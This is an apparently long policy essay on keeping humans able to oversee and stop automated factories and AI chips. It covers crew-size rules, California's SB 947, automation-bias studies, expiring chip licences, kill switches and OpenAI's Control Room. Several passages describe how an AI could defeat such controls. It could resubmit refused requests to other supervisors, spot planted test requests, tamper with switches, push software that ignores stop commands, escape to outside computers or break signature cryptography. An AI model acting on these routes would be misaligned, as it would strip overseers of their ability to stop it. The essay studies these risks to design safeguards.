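Since June 10, 2024, the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has required most trains to carry at least two crew members. The crew is usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who leads the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. Crews had shrunk from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some railways had started to run trains with one.

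The FRA issued the rule more than a decade after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The explosions and fires killed 47 people. The agency proposed a minimum crew in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency tried again. Six railways and two trade associations challenged the final rule, but the Eleventh Circuit upheld it 2–1 on August 11, 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

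Critics still object that the FRA lacks substantial data showing that a second person is necessary, and National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* repeats this argument. The judges replied that an agency may act on other evidence. The FRA had pointed out that some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, that the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose more than 40% between 2013 and 2022, and that a lone engineer has nobody to correct a mistake or take over in a medical emergency. It also cited crew members' accounts of close calls.

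The rule has several exceptions. Trains that people operate by remote control are exempt. Smaller railways may continue one-person operations established at least two years before the rule, and may start new ones that carry no hazardous cargo, if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. The largest railways need approval, which they get if they show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two.

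That standard makes sense for preventing accidents, but it would undermine a law meant to keep people in control. Better automation makes it easier to show that a smaller crew is safe, so the requirement would disappear as the machines became more independent. If a robot factory had not injured anyone for five years, its owner could make a good case for removing the last supervisor without showing that anyone could still stop the factory.

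A law that requires only a number of people also does not require them to have any particular skills. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), a union that supported the FRA in court, wants Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor by law. In a BLET statement, its president, Mark Wallace, distinguished "protecting a number" from protecting the qualified people who do the work. If a law required only that two people be in the example factory, the owner could hire two guards who had never worked on a robot.

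### A human to corroborate a dismissal

California has chosen to require a human decision rather than a human presence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. Starting July 1, 2027, it will ban employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other American state has such a ban.

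The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), also covers decisions that rest "primarily" on such a system. The employer must then direct a human to corroborate the result. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker must receive written notice that a system was the main basis for the decision and that a human reviewed it.

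The weak point in the corroboration requirement is that the reviewer may rely on the data that produced the result instead of consulting personnel files, colleagues or witnesses. Suppose software in the example factory recommends dismissing a technician because the repair log shows slow work. A manager could check the same log and confirm the recommendation. If the log did not record that the technician had been waiting for parts, the manager would repeat the software's mistake.

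Legislators had considered stronger wording. An early version required an "independent investigation" whenever a system's output assisted a decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. A later version required one only when a decision relied primarily on the system, according to another of the legislature's analyses. The enacted law does not require an investigation. It also lacks a right for workers to sue for damages, which appears in the earlier versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

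The remaining rules still have some force, because once someone has shown that a system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the law does not require the reviewer to be trained or to spend a minimum amount of time. An employer could comply by having one manager confirm a long list of dismissals in an afternoon, provided the manager looked at some data for each.

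Another clause, more directly relevant to shutdown leverage, bars employers from using an automated system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. If technicians had a legal right to stop work, the clause should prevent a factory's AI from identifying those most likely to strike and dismissing them in advance.

### How the role becomes nominal

Growth alone can turn a human role into a formality, without the owner or an AI breaking the law. Suppose each of the 1,000 robots in the example factory refers one decision a day to a human supervisor. In an eight-hour shift, the supervisor has about 29 seconds for each decision. If the owner expands to 5,000 robots without hiring anyone, the supervisor has less than 6 seconds for each.

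Habit has a similar effect. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a supervisor who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will rarely hear a complaint. Examining each request carefully would delay production and almost never reveal a danger. The owner may then let any request left unanswered for a minute go ahead by default, and the factory would run normally even if the supervisor stopped responding.

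A supervisor also needs to understand what a request would do to refuse it sensibly, and the AI may be the only source of explanations. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Supervisors who learn their job with an AI's help might therefore be less able to check its work, though a short experiment on programmers is only rough evidence about supervisors.

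In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. They do not reliably recognise the algorithm's mistakes, and they override good advice as well as bad.

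Green also argued that such policies can do harm, because a human in the process makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and gives the agency and the seller someone else to blame when it fails. He would instead make an agency show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then submit both claims to public review.

More recent experiments mostly support his view of human reviewers. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This is close to the situation in SB 947, where a person has to confirm a system's judgement about a worker.

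People with professional knowledge can still be misled by a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given correct recommendations.

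The largest effects of this kind may come from people who do not think the problem through at all. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people in three experiments and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. In a later experiment, people did better when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, but the assistant's wrong answers still misled many of them.

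All these experiments measure whether people notice mistakes, usually within a single session. A supervisor in a factory might do worse after months of uneventful work, or better after getting to know the machines. Stopping a factory can also require much less understanding than correcting its mistakes. If a government ordered every robot factory to shut down, a supervisor who never spotted a bad repair plan could still carry out the order, provided they had a working shutdown switch.

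### Training, time and a right to refuse

Defenders of human oversight can answer that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs. A legislature could specify the job as carefully as the port contract specifies the number of crane operators. The case of the doctors in Pakistan suggests that general training in AI is not enough, but a supervisor could also practise on the actual machines, including shutting them down and running them by hand.

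The law can more easily regulate how long a supervisor spends on a request than how much attention they give it. If it required at least five minutes for each of the example factory's 1,000 daily requests, one person could handle 96 in a shift and the owner would need 11 supervisors. The owner would then want to combine requests, for instance by asking for approval of a whole day's repairs at once, so the law would have to define a single decision, perhaps as one action on one machine. It should also treat an unanswered request as refused, so that work waits until the supervisor approves it.

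A right to refuse needs several protections, most obviously against dismissal. In 2026, California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill that would protect health workers' choices about whether to override an AI's clinical advice. Tobey and colleagues add that it would stop developers and health providers from using those choices as a defence when patients sue over harm from the advice. This would address part of Green's complaint about blame. SB 947 bans retaliation against workers who assert their rights under it, but has no clause specifically for a reviewer who keeps disagreeing with the software.

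Refusal should also take no more effort than approval. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. A supervisor who could approve with one click but had to write a report after every refusal would probably react the same way.

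The AI must also not be able to ask one supervisor after another until one approves. If five supervisors would each independently refuse a dangerous request 80% of the time, and the AI could submit it to them in turn, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. One refusal should therefore block the request with all supervisors until something relevant has changed.

A regulator could test whether supervisors catch dangerous requests by slipping fake ones in among the genuine requests. Suppose it uses ten fakes and requires a supervisor to refuse at least six. A supervisor who catches 80% of dangerous requests would pass about 97% of the time, one who catches 40% about one time in six, and one who catches 10% about once in 7,000 tests. The AI would need to be unable to recognise the fakes, or it could warn the supervisor. This test would provide the kind of evidence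 Green wants, but only about errors the regulator had thought of.

### When the person leaves

The law can require a careful, well-trained supervisor on site even if the machines work perfectly well without one. If the example factory must keep one supervisor on site and that supervisor walks out in protest, the 1,000 robots keep working. Production stops only if the owner obeys the law and halts it, or if the authorities arrive and halt it. The requirement may be enough for an honest owner, but it gives no protection against an owner who prefers to pay the fine or an AI that has stopped following the owner's orders.

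A nominal supervisor is also easy to replace. If the job consists of being present and approving requests, the owner can hire someone else the same day, and the factory will be legal again. The 20 technicians have more leverage as long as the robots cannot repair one another, because any replacement would need to know how to repair them. The dockworkers had even more leverage because the cranes stopped immediately without operators.

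Railways show how a device can turn a legal requirement into a technical one. Under the FRA's rule, a train with only one crew member generally needs an alerter, which monitors whether the engineer is using the controls. If it detects no activity for a certain period, it sounds alarms, and if the engineer does not respond, it applies the brakes. On an ordinary two-person train, no such device links the conductor to the brakes. If the conductor got off, the train could keep moving, although the railway would be breaking the rule.

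A factory could also have an alerter, which would stop the robots unless the supervisor responded every few minutes. A walkout would then halt production within minutes, whether or not the owner agreed. But an alerter detects only activity, so it couldn't tell whether the supervisor was exercising judgement, and a device that imitated the supervisor's responses could satisfy it. The machines could also reach it, as they could the off switch in the NASA team's lunar factory.

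A person whose work the factory does not need may still be able to stop it by command. A supervisor who can reach the main power switch, and who knows about any backup supply, might shut down all 1,000 robots in a minute. This is a reason to require a person on site, as San Mateo County has proposed for some robots, rather than only someone who approves decisions remotely. The law would have to guarantee the supervisor access to the switch and regular practice in using it, and forbid the owner from adding power sources that the switch does not control.

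## Permission that must be renewed or can be revoked

A supervisor can shut down the example factory only by reaching the main switch. Designers can also build permission into the machines themselves, so that people can end it from far away. One way is a stop command, which works only if someone sends it and the machines receive and obey it. The alternative is a licence that expires, so that the machines stop unless people renew it.

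The difference matters most when communications fail. If a storm or a hostile AI cuts the factory's connection, robots that rely on a stop command keep working because it never arrives, while robots with an expiring licence stop when it isn't renewed. Engineers call the second design a dead man's switch, and the alerter on a one-person train is an example. Petrie (2025) chose this design for AI chips in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place.

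### How an expiring licence works

The AI policy literature calls the use of such licences for chips "offline licensing". *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) credits the idea to two earlier groups, one led by Onni Aarne and the other by Gabriel Kulp, and describes a simple version. The licence is a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an amount of permitted use. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator holds. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check the signature but cannot produce one.

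When the chip starts up, it checks its memory for a valid licence. The licence must be for that chip, have a higher number than any the chip has already used, permit a sensible amount of use and have a genuine signature. If the licence is valid, the chip records the number, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice, and adds the permitted use to a meter. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

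Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, and his sample licence permits 10^15 of them. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, would use these up in about 6.8 days, close to the example factory's 7 days. But an owner who ran the chip at half speed could make the licence last almost two weeks. A licence with an expiry date would avoid this, though the chip would then need a clock that the owner could not turn back.

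*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that people could deliver licences on physical media, without an internet connection. Governments could therefore use licensing as a "pause button" even for chips that their owners keep off every network.

### The longest delay before a stop

If the people who renew the example factory's licence decide to stop the factory, its robots run for another 7 days if the decision comes just after a renewal, and for 3.5 days on average if it comes at a random moment. The licence period is the longest possible delay, provided that the lock works and the owner has no other licences in reserve.

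An owner with four unused weekly licences could keep the chip running for up to 35 days, counting the licence in use. Petrie suggests that regulators could refuse to issue more licences until the chip provides signed evidence that it has used the old ones. Early renewal could also build up a reserve. If each renewal added 7 days to the time remaining, an owner who renewed daily would gain 6 days each time. The law should instead make each licence run for 7 days from its date of issue.

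A longer licence gives people more time to fix a fault in the licensing system, but it also delays a deliberate stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a processor that could block an AI chip unless it received regular updates, for example every three months. People who withheld an update to stop the chip might then have to wait about as long as the example factory's spare parts last. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time after a network failure to send new ones by satellite or carry them in by hand.

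Frequent renewal makes a short licence more tolerant of faults. If people renew a 7-day licence only on its last day, a one-day failure can halt the factory. If they issue a new 7-day licence every day, the factory can keep running for about 6 days without contact, and it still stops within 7 days of the last renewal.

But people would be tempted to automate a daily task. In one version of Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's system immediately signs requests from approved chips. The machines then keep running when people do nothing, as they would if requests that a supervisor left unanswered went ahead by default. Stopping them again requires a command, this time telling the licensing server to refuse requests. That command is still easier to deliver than one to the machines, because the server is in a known place and people control it. If an AI ran the server, that advantage could disappear.

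### Proposals to license AI chips

Chips are a natural place for such a lock because only a few companies make advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends considering offline licensing when AI work is risky enough or the chip's owner is not trusted. The other mechanisms the paper covers would verify what chips compute, how they are connected and where they are.

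In 2024 Petrie estimated that manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. Physical attacks could defeat this version, so he expected a stronger one, built into the circuits of new chips, to follow in two to four years.

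Petrie's 2025 paper describes a stronger version. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would check licences independently and perform a simple but essential operation, such as addition or passing data along. Without a valid licence, the block would stop performing that operation, and the chip's results would be wrong. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the rest of the chip.

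A legislature could require such a lock in the servers that direct the example factory's robots, in each robot, or in both. A lock in the servers would need only a few licences, but it would not stop robots that could work without the servers.

### Chip security bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no known law requires AI chips to stop working without a licence. The American bill that comes closest, the Chip Security Act, is meant to locate chips rather than disable them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips.

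The bill's sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and it gained important support at the end of 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The three are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines.

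If Congress later required licensing, tracking would make it more effective. A regulator that learned chips were missing could refuse to license them, and they would soon be useless to whoever had them. Without licensing, the regulator might know where smuggled chips were and still be unable to stop people from using them.

Lawmakers have also considered stop commands for AI systems. In August 2026, they were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

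### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia argued against kill switches built into chips in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that such a switch would be a permanent flaw that the owner could not control and that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found security flaws in it. Reber did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

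Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the American government can disable. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote tracking and shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door. Petrie also sees a possible commercial benefit, since the government might allow sales of licensed chips to customers who cannot buy them now.

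The industry has been less consistent on tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, Newsroom America reported. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, according to Faisal. Neither the staff's reported remark nor the announcement means that Nvidia now accepts disabling.

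Reber's objection applies most strongly to stop commands. Anyone who could forge one might halt every chip that accepted it, perhaps in the middle of a war. Expiring licences involve no stop command. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue extra licences to keep chips running, but could not use it to cut short licences the regulator had already issued.

Attackers could still stop licensed chips by destroying the regulator's keys, blocking the delivery of licences or putting pressure on the regulator. Each chip would run until its licence expired, so the owner of the example factory would have up to 7 days to respond, or less if the licences were shorter.

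### RAND's proposals for updates and control

A stop command works only if the machine's software obeys it, and an update could change that. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest that robots receive updates only while at rest and wired to an authorized charging station. This would ensure that robots regularly got security fixes, prevent updates from going wrong in the middle of a task, and make it harder for a hijacker to install malicious software.

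They would also forbid AGI to create or download software that controls robots unless a person directly authorizes and supervises it. In the example factory, the rule would be meant to stop an AI from giving the 1,000 robots new software that ignored stop commands. A law on factories should extend the rule to any AI that can write such software, whether or not it counts as AGI.

The charging stations could also deliver licences, although RAND does not propose this. Robots have to recharge anyway, and a wired connection is harder to intercept than a radio signal. Orders sent this way would be too slow for an emergency, because each robot would receive them only when it next recharged.

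RAND's proposals include an encrypted wireless channel that only authorized people could use to send robots urgent orders. They could direct a robot away from danger, as air traffic controllers direct pilots, or take over one that had malfunctioned or been hijacked. Vermeer and colleagues would ban most other wireless reception. But the channel would be an attractive target, since a hijacker who gained access could command every connected robot.

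Stopping a robot can be dangerous too. A drone that switches off in the air will fall, so Vermeer and colleagues want robots to have safe-shutdown modes. A malfunctioning robot should above all avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe area to wait for repair. An expired licence should trigger the same behaviour. In the example factory, an hour would probably be enough for the robots to put down their loads and clear the aisles. The law would have to limit this extra time, because an extra week would double the longest delay.

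### Machines disabled from a distance

Companies can already disable some industrial machines remotely. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some ended up in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the thieves found that they had been locked remotely. CNN's source, a businessman in the Melitopol area, said that the thieves were looking for people who could bypass the lock, and that even if they failed, they could make money by selling the machines for parts.

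The stop command worked on the tractors and harvesters because someone wanted to send it, the machines could receive it, and their software carried it out. A thief who expected the lock could have tried to keep the machines from receiving the command. An expiring licence would have stopped them even then, but it would also have stopped machines belonging to Ukrainian farmers whom the war had cut off from the dealer.

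In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML and its Taiwanese customer TSMC had ways to disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely. No one has used this ability in an invasion, so nobody outside the companies knows how well it would work if the invader cut communications first.

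The machines also need such frequent upkeep that, according to Bloomberg, they would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. If the stop command failed, refusing to supply parts could still stop them. Faisal reports that under the MATCH Act, ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The US government could then block maintenance by refusing a permit, even if the machines had no built-in lock.

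### OpenAI's halt system

A stop command can take effect very quickly when its sender also runs the computers. In November 2026 OpenAI said it could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this, which tracks every job that runs a model in the company's research infrastructure, including training and testing jobs.

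Control Room also works partly like a dead man's switch, because the models stop producing output if it fails. OpenAI built it to survive failures elsewhere in the company's systems. Together, these features avoid a common weakness of stop commands, which is that an attacker can prevent a stop by disabling the system that sends them. However, a fault in Control Room could interrupt research across the company.

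The 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to intervene, not when the model starts to misbehave. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop. If people take an hour to notice a problem and another hour to agree on what to do, a faster switch makes little difference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, therefore treats monitoring and sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, as separate safeguards.

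OpenAI's system stops models on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It would presumably not stop a copy that had escaped to someone else's computers. A factory owner could build something similar for robots, but a government could use it against the owner's wishes only if the government controlled the system.

### Stolen keys and accidental stoppages

Anyone with the regulator's private key can issue valid licences, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group. Suppose n people hold keys and any k of them can renew a licence together. A thief then needs k keys to forge one. To stop the factory,

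n − k + 1

people must refuse, because that leaves fewer than k willing to sign.

The example factory has two licence-holders. If both must sign, a thief needs both keys to forge permission, but either person can stop the factory alone by refusing. If one signature is enough, a single stolen key will keep the factory running, and both people must refuse to sign to stop it. With three holders and two required signatures, a thief needs two keys to forge permission, and two holders must refuse to stop the factory.

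The same formula gives the number of keys whose accidental loss would stop the factory, or the number of holders a saboteur must bribe or threaten. Making it easier for people to refuse therefore also makes the factory easier to sabotage. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of keys in several places to protect against loss, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

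Forgetting to renew a permission can also have large effects, even when nobody intended the permission as a way to stop the system. In December 2018, a digital certificate expired in network software made by the Swedish company Ericsson, and up to 32 million people who used the British network O2 lost mobile data for about a day.

If one in every 1,000 weekly renewals failed, the example factory would stop by accident about once in 19 years. That may be tolerable for one owner, but a country with 1,000 such factories would have about one accidental stoppage a week. If all the factories relied on one licensing server, they might stop together. After a few such failures, owners would have a good argument for longer licences, which would reduce people's ability to stop the machines quickly.

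### Locks that the machine does not need

The main weakness of both stop commands and licences is that they lock a robot that is otherwise in working order. Anyone who removes the lock can use the robot as before, without having to replace a missing supply such as joint fluid.

In 2021, for example, Nvidia began to limit how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, hoping to leave more for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model in some configurations. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was offering software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Petrie thinks a licence would be simpler to build than this limit, because the chip would not have to distinguish mining from other work. But a simpler lock is not necessarily harder to remove, and an owner would have far more to gain from unlocking a factory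 than a graphics card.

Petrie's security blocks would make the lock more like a physical need, since the chip could not compute properly without them. It still would not be a real physical need, because the same chip could do the same work if its designers had left the blocks out. Petrie mainly aims to stop a group with perhaps $1 billion to spend from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. The lock might do that if each chip took weeks of expert work to unlock. But a few dozen powerful chips might be enough to direct the example factory's robots, so a lock that protected large data centres could still fail at the factory.

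A capable AI might also find flaws in the mathematics behind digital signatures. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security block in every chip, some without cryptography, so that one discovery would not defeat them all. This would not help with chips that have no security blocks. Manufacturers have already sold many of these, and an AI that could design and make its own chips would have no reason to include the blocks.

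## What each approach costs

Renewing a licence costs almost nothing, since the example factory's two licence-holders could do it in a few minutes a week, but other rules cost far more. Capability-based rules tend to be expensive from the start, while dependency-based rules cost little at first and become more expensive as automation improves.

Under a capability-based rule, owners lose the use of forbidden machines on the day the rule takes effect. A 30-kilogram lifting limit would close the example factory until its owner had replaced or weakened all 1,000 robots, and the loss would grow if the forbidden robots kept getting better. Only a limit above what engineers can already build would cause no loss at first.

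A rule that requires human repair costs the owner nothing while no machine can do the work, because the owner has to employ technicians anyway. Suppose a factory's 20 technicians cost $2 million a year. When repair robots can first do the job for the same amount, the rule still costs nothing. If the price of robot repair then halves every five years, the rule costs $1 million a year after five years and $1.5 million after ten. At these wages, the extra repair bill can never exceed $2 million a year while the factory stays the same size. The larger cost comes if the owner wants to expand and cannot find enough technicians.

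### How required human work limits output

If a law requires h hours of human work for each unit of output, and people can supply H hours in total, then

output ≤ H / h,

however many robots there are. Suppose the law requires one technician for every 50 robots, which is the example factory's present ratio. If technicians work 1,800 hours a year, that is 36 hours for each robot. The 20 technicians supply 36,000 hours, so the factory can run 1,000 robots and no more. A country with 100,000 qualified technicians could run 5 million.

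The limit matters most when robots multiply quickly. Ten doublings would turn the factory's 1,000 robots into 1,024,000, and at the same ratio the owner would need 20,480 technicians. If the fleet doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar think self-replicating robots might at first, the owner would have to find half of those technicians in the tenth year. After another ten doublings, the owner would need about 21 million technicians.

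A rule that requires a person for each repair, with no fixed ratio, would be much cheaper. The 20 technicians handle only about 200 breakdowns a year, or ten each. If a repair takes 20 hours, they have time for 1,800, enough for 9,000 robots, so the fleet could double three times before the owner had to hire anyone. If the owner built more reliable robots, so that one in 50 failed each year instead of one in five, the same technicians could look after 90,000. But this would also make a refusal to repair less powerful, because half of the robots would still be running after 34 years instead of three.

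The number of people needed for authorization depends on what they authorize. Two people can renew a single licence for a million robots as easily as for a thousand. If a supervisor must spend five minutes on one decision a day for each robot, doubling a fleet of a thousand robots ten times raises the number of supervisors from 11 to 10,667. Under the dockworkers' contract, as under the technician ratio, staffing grows with the number of machines, because a busy terminal needs another operator for each remotely operated yard crane it adds.

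### Economists on tasks that resist automation

Economists who study AI and growth have analysed the same kind of limit, though usually for tasks that machines cannot do rather than tasks that the law reserves for people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks "weak links". In their model, production consists of many tasks that can each use people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and they assume it is below 1. Every task is then essential, and total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task even if machines do an infinite amount of everything else.

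The bottleneck formula is the extreme case in which σ is zero and no substitution is possible. A less extreme case shows how slowly the limit can make itself felt. Suppose σ is 0.5, human repair makes up 2% of a factory's costs, and the amount of repair stays fixed while everything else grows k-fold. Output then grows by a factor of

1 / (0.98/k + 0.02).

When everything else doubles once, output rises 1.96-fold, so the fixed amount of repair hardly matters. After ten doublings, output is only about 48 times its original level instead of 1,024 times, and it can never exceed 50 times that level. A legislature might therefore see little economic harm from a repair rule for years and then a great deal.

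Jones and Tonetti also explain why the cost of blocking automation starts near zero. Firms hand a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved faster by at least 3 percentage points a year in the American industries they studied. At 3 points, a machine that was as good as a person when the law blocked it would be twice as good about 23 years later.

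Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had used ever better machines for the tasks they had already automated. About 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. A maintenance rule would reduce growth far less, because it would apply to a few tasks and not the whole economy. The figure is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call "heroic".

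In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider. If this is right, a rule that reserved an essential task for people would become expensive much sooner.

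Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. He models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. This result is awkward for a dependency-based rule because it suggests that the jobs a law could reserve for people with the least economic loss are those that industry can most easily do without.

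Physical work may take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's model. If computing power is limited, people can keep these tasks because automating them costs too much. If it is unlimited, human work persists when at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. A ban on robots servicing robots would have the same effect if owners obeyed it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects human checking to be the last bottleneck. It argues that even if AI does 99% of the execution, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight will hold back growth. A law requiring careful human approval of each decision would make that bottleneck permanent.

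### Petrol attendants in Oregon and New Jersey

Petrol stations are one of the few cases where the cost of a legally required human role has been measured. *The Impact of Self-Service Bans in the Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) reports that 23 American states barred drivers from filling their own tanks in 1968. By 1992, only New Jersey and Oregon still did, and close to 80% of petrol sales nationwide were self-service.

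In January 2018, Oregon began allowing self-service petrol in counties with fewer than 40,000 people and kept the ban elsewhere. *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (Melo, 2023) compares daily station prices in the two groups of counties from 2016 to 2019. Allowing self-service lowered the price by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon, about 1.5% of a $3 price. That saves a household with three drivers about $90 a year. Melo expects the saving to be larger in cities and in New Jersey, where wages are higher.

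Oregon Economic Analysis' *Self-Service Gas and Taxes* (2012) gave an earlier estimate of 3 to 5 cents, but this is weaker evidence than Melo's because it rested only on a comparison with neighbouring Washington. Melo also quotes a former head of New Jersey's petrol retailers' association, who predicted savings of 15 cents or more. Billions of people live in countries with similar bans, including China, India and Brazil, but those countries have not changed their rules in a way that would let economists measure the effect.

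A spokeswoman for the motoring organisation AAA said that Oregon's ban was not a significant factor in its petrol prices and that the whole region has long had expensive petrol (East Oregonian, *AAA*, 2023). *Motor Fuels*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the ban among several causes of Oregon's prices, alongside transport costs and taxes. Neither view contradicts Melo, because 4.4 cents is too little to explain why one state's petrol costs much more than another's. For the same reason, the fact that petrol is cheaper in New Jersey than in New York or Pennsylvania (Fortune, 2023) is weak evidence against Melo. Scott (2007), in *Fill'er Up*, argues that the bans make good sense. Some of what drivers pay goes to attendants as wages, so the higher price is not all a loss to society.

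Staff shortages can reduce service in ways that prices do not show. Before Oregon repealed most of its ban on self-service gas in 2023, a grocers' association said that half the pumps at most stations were already closed because there was nobody to run them, according to Boing Boing's *Oregon motorists can soon pump their own gas, ending decades-long ban* (2023). The association supported the repeal, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Still, the bottleneck formula predicts such closures when there are more pumps than the available attendants can serve.

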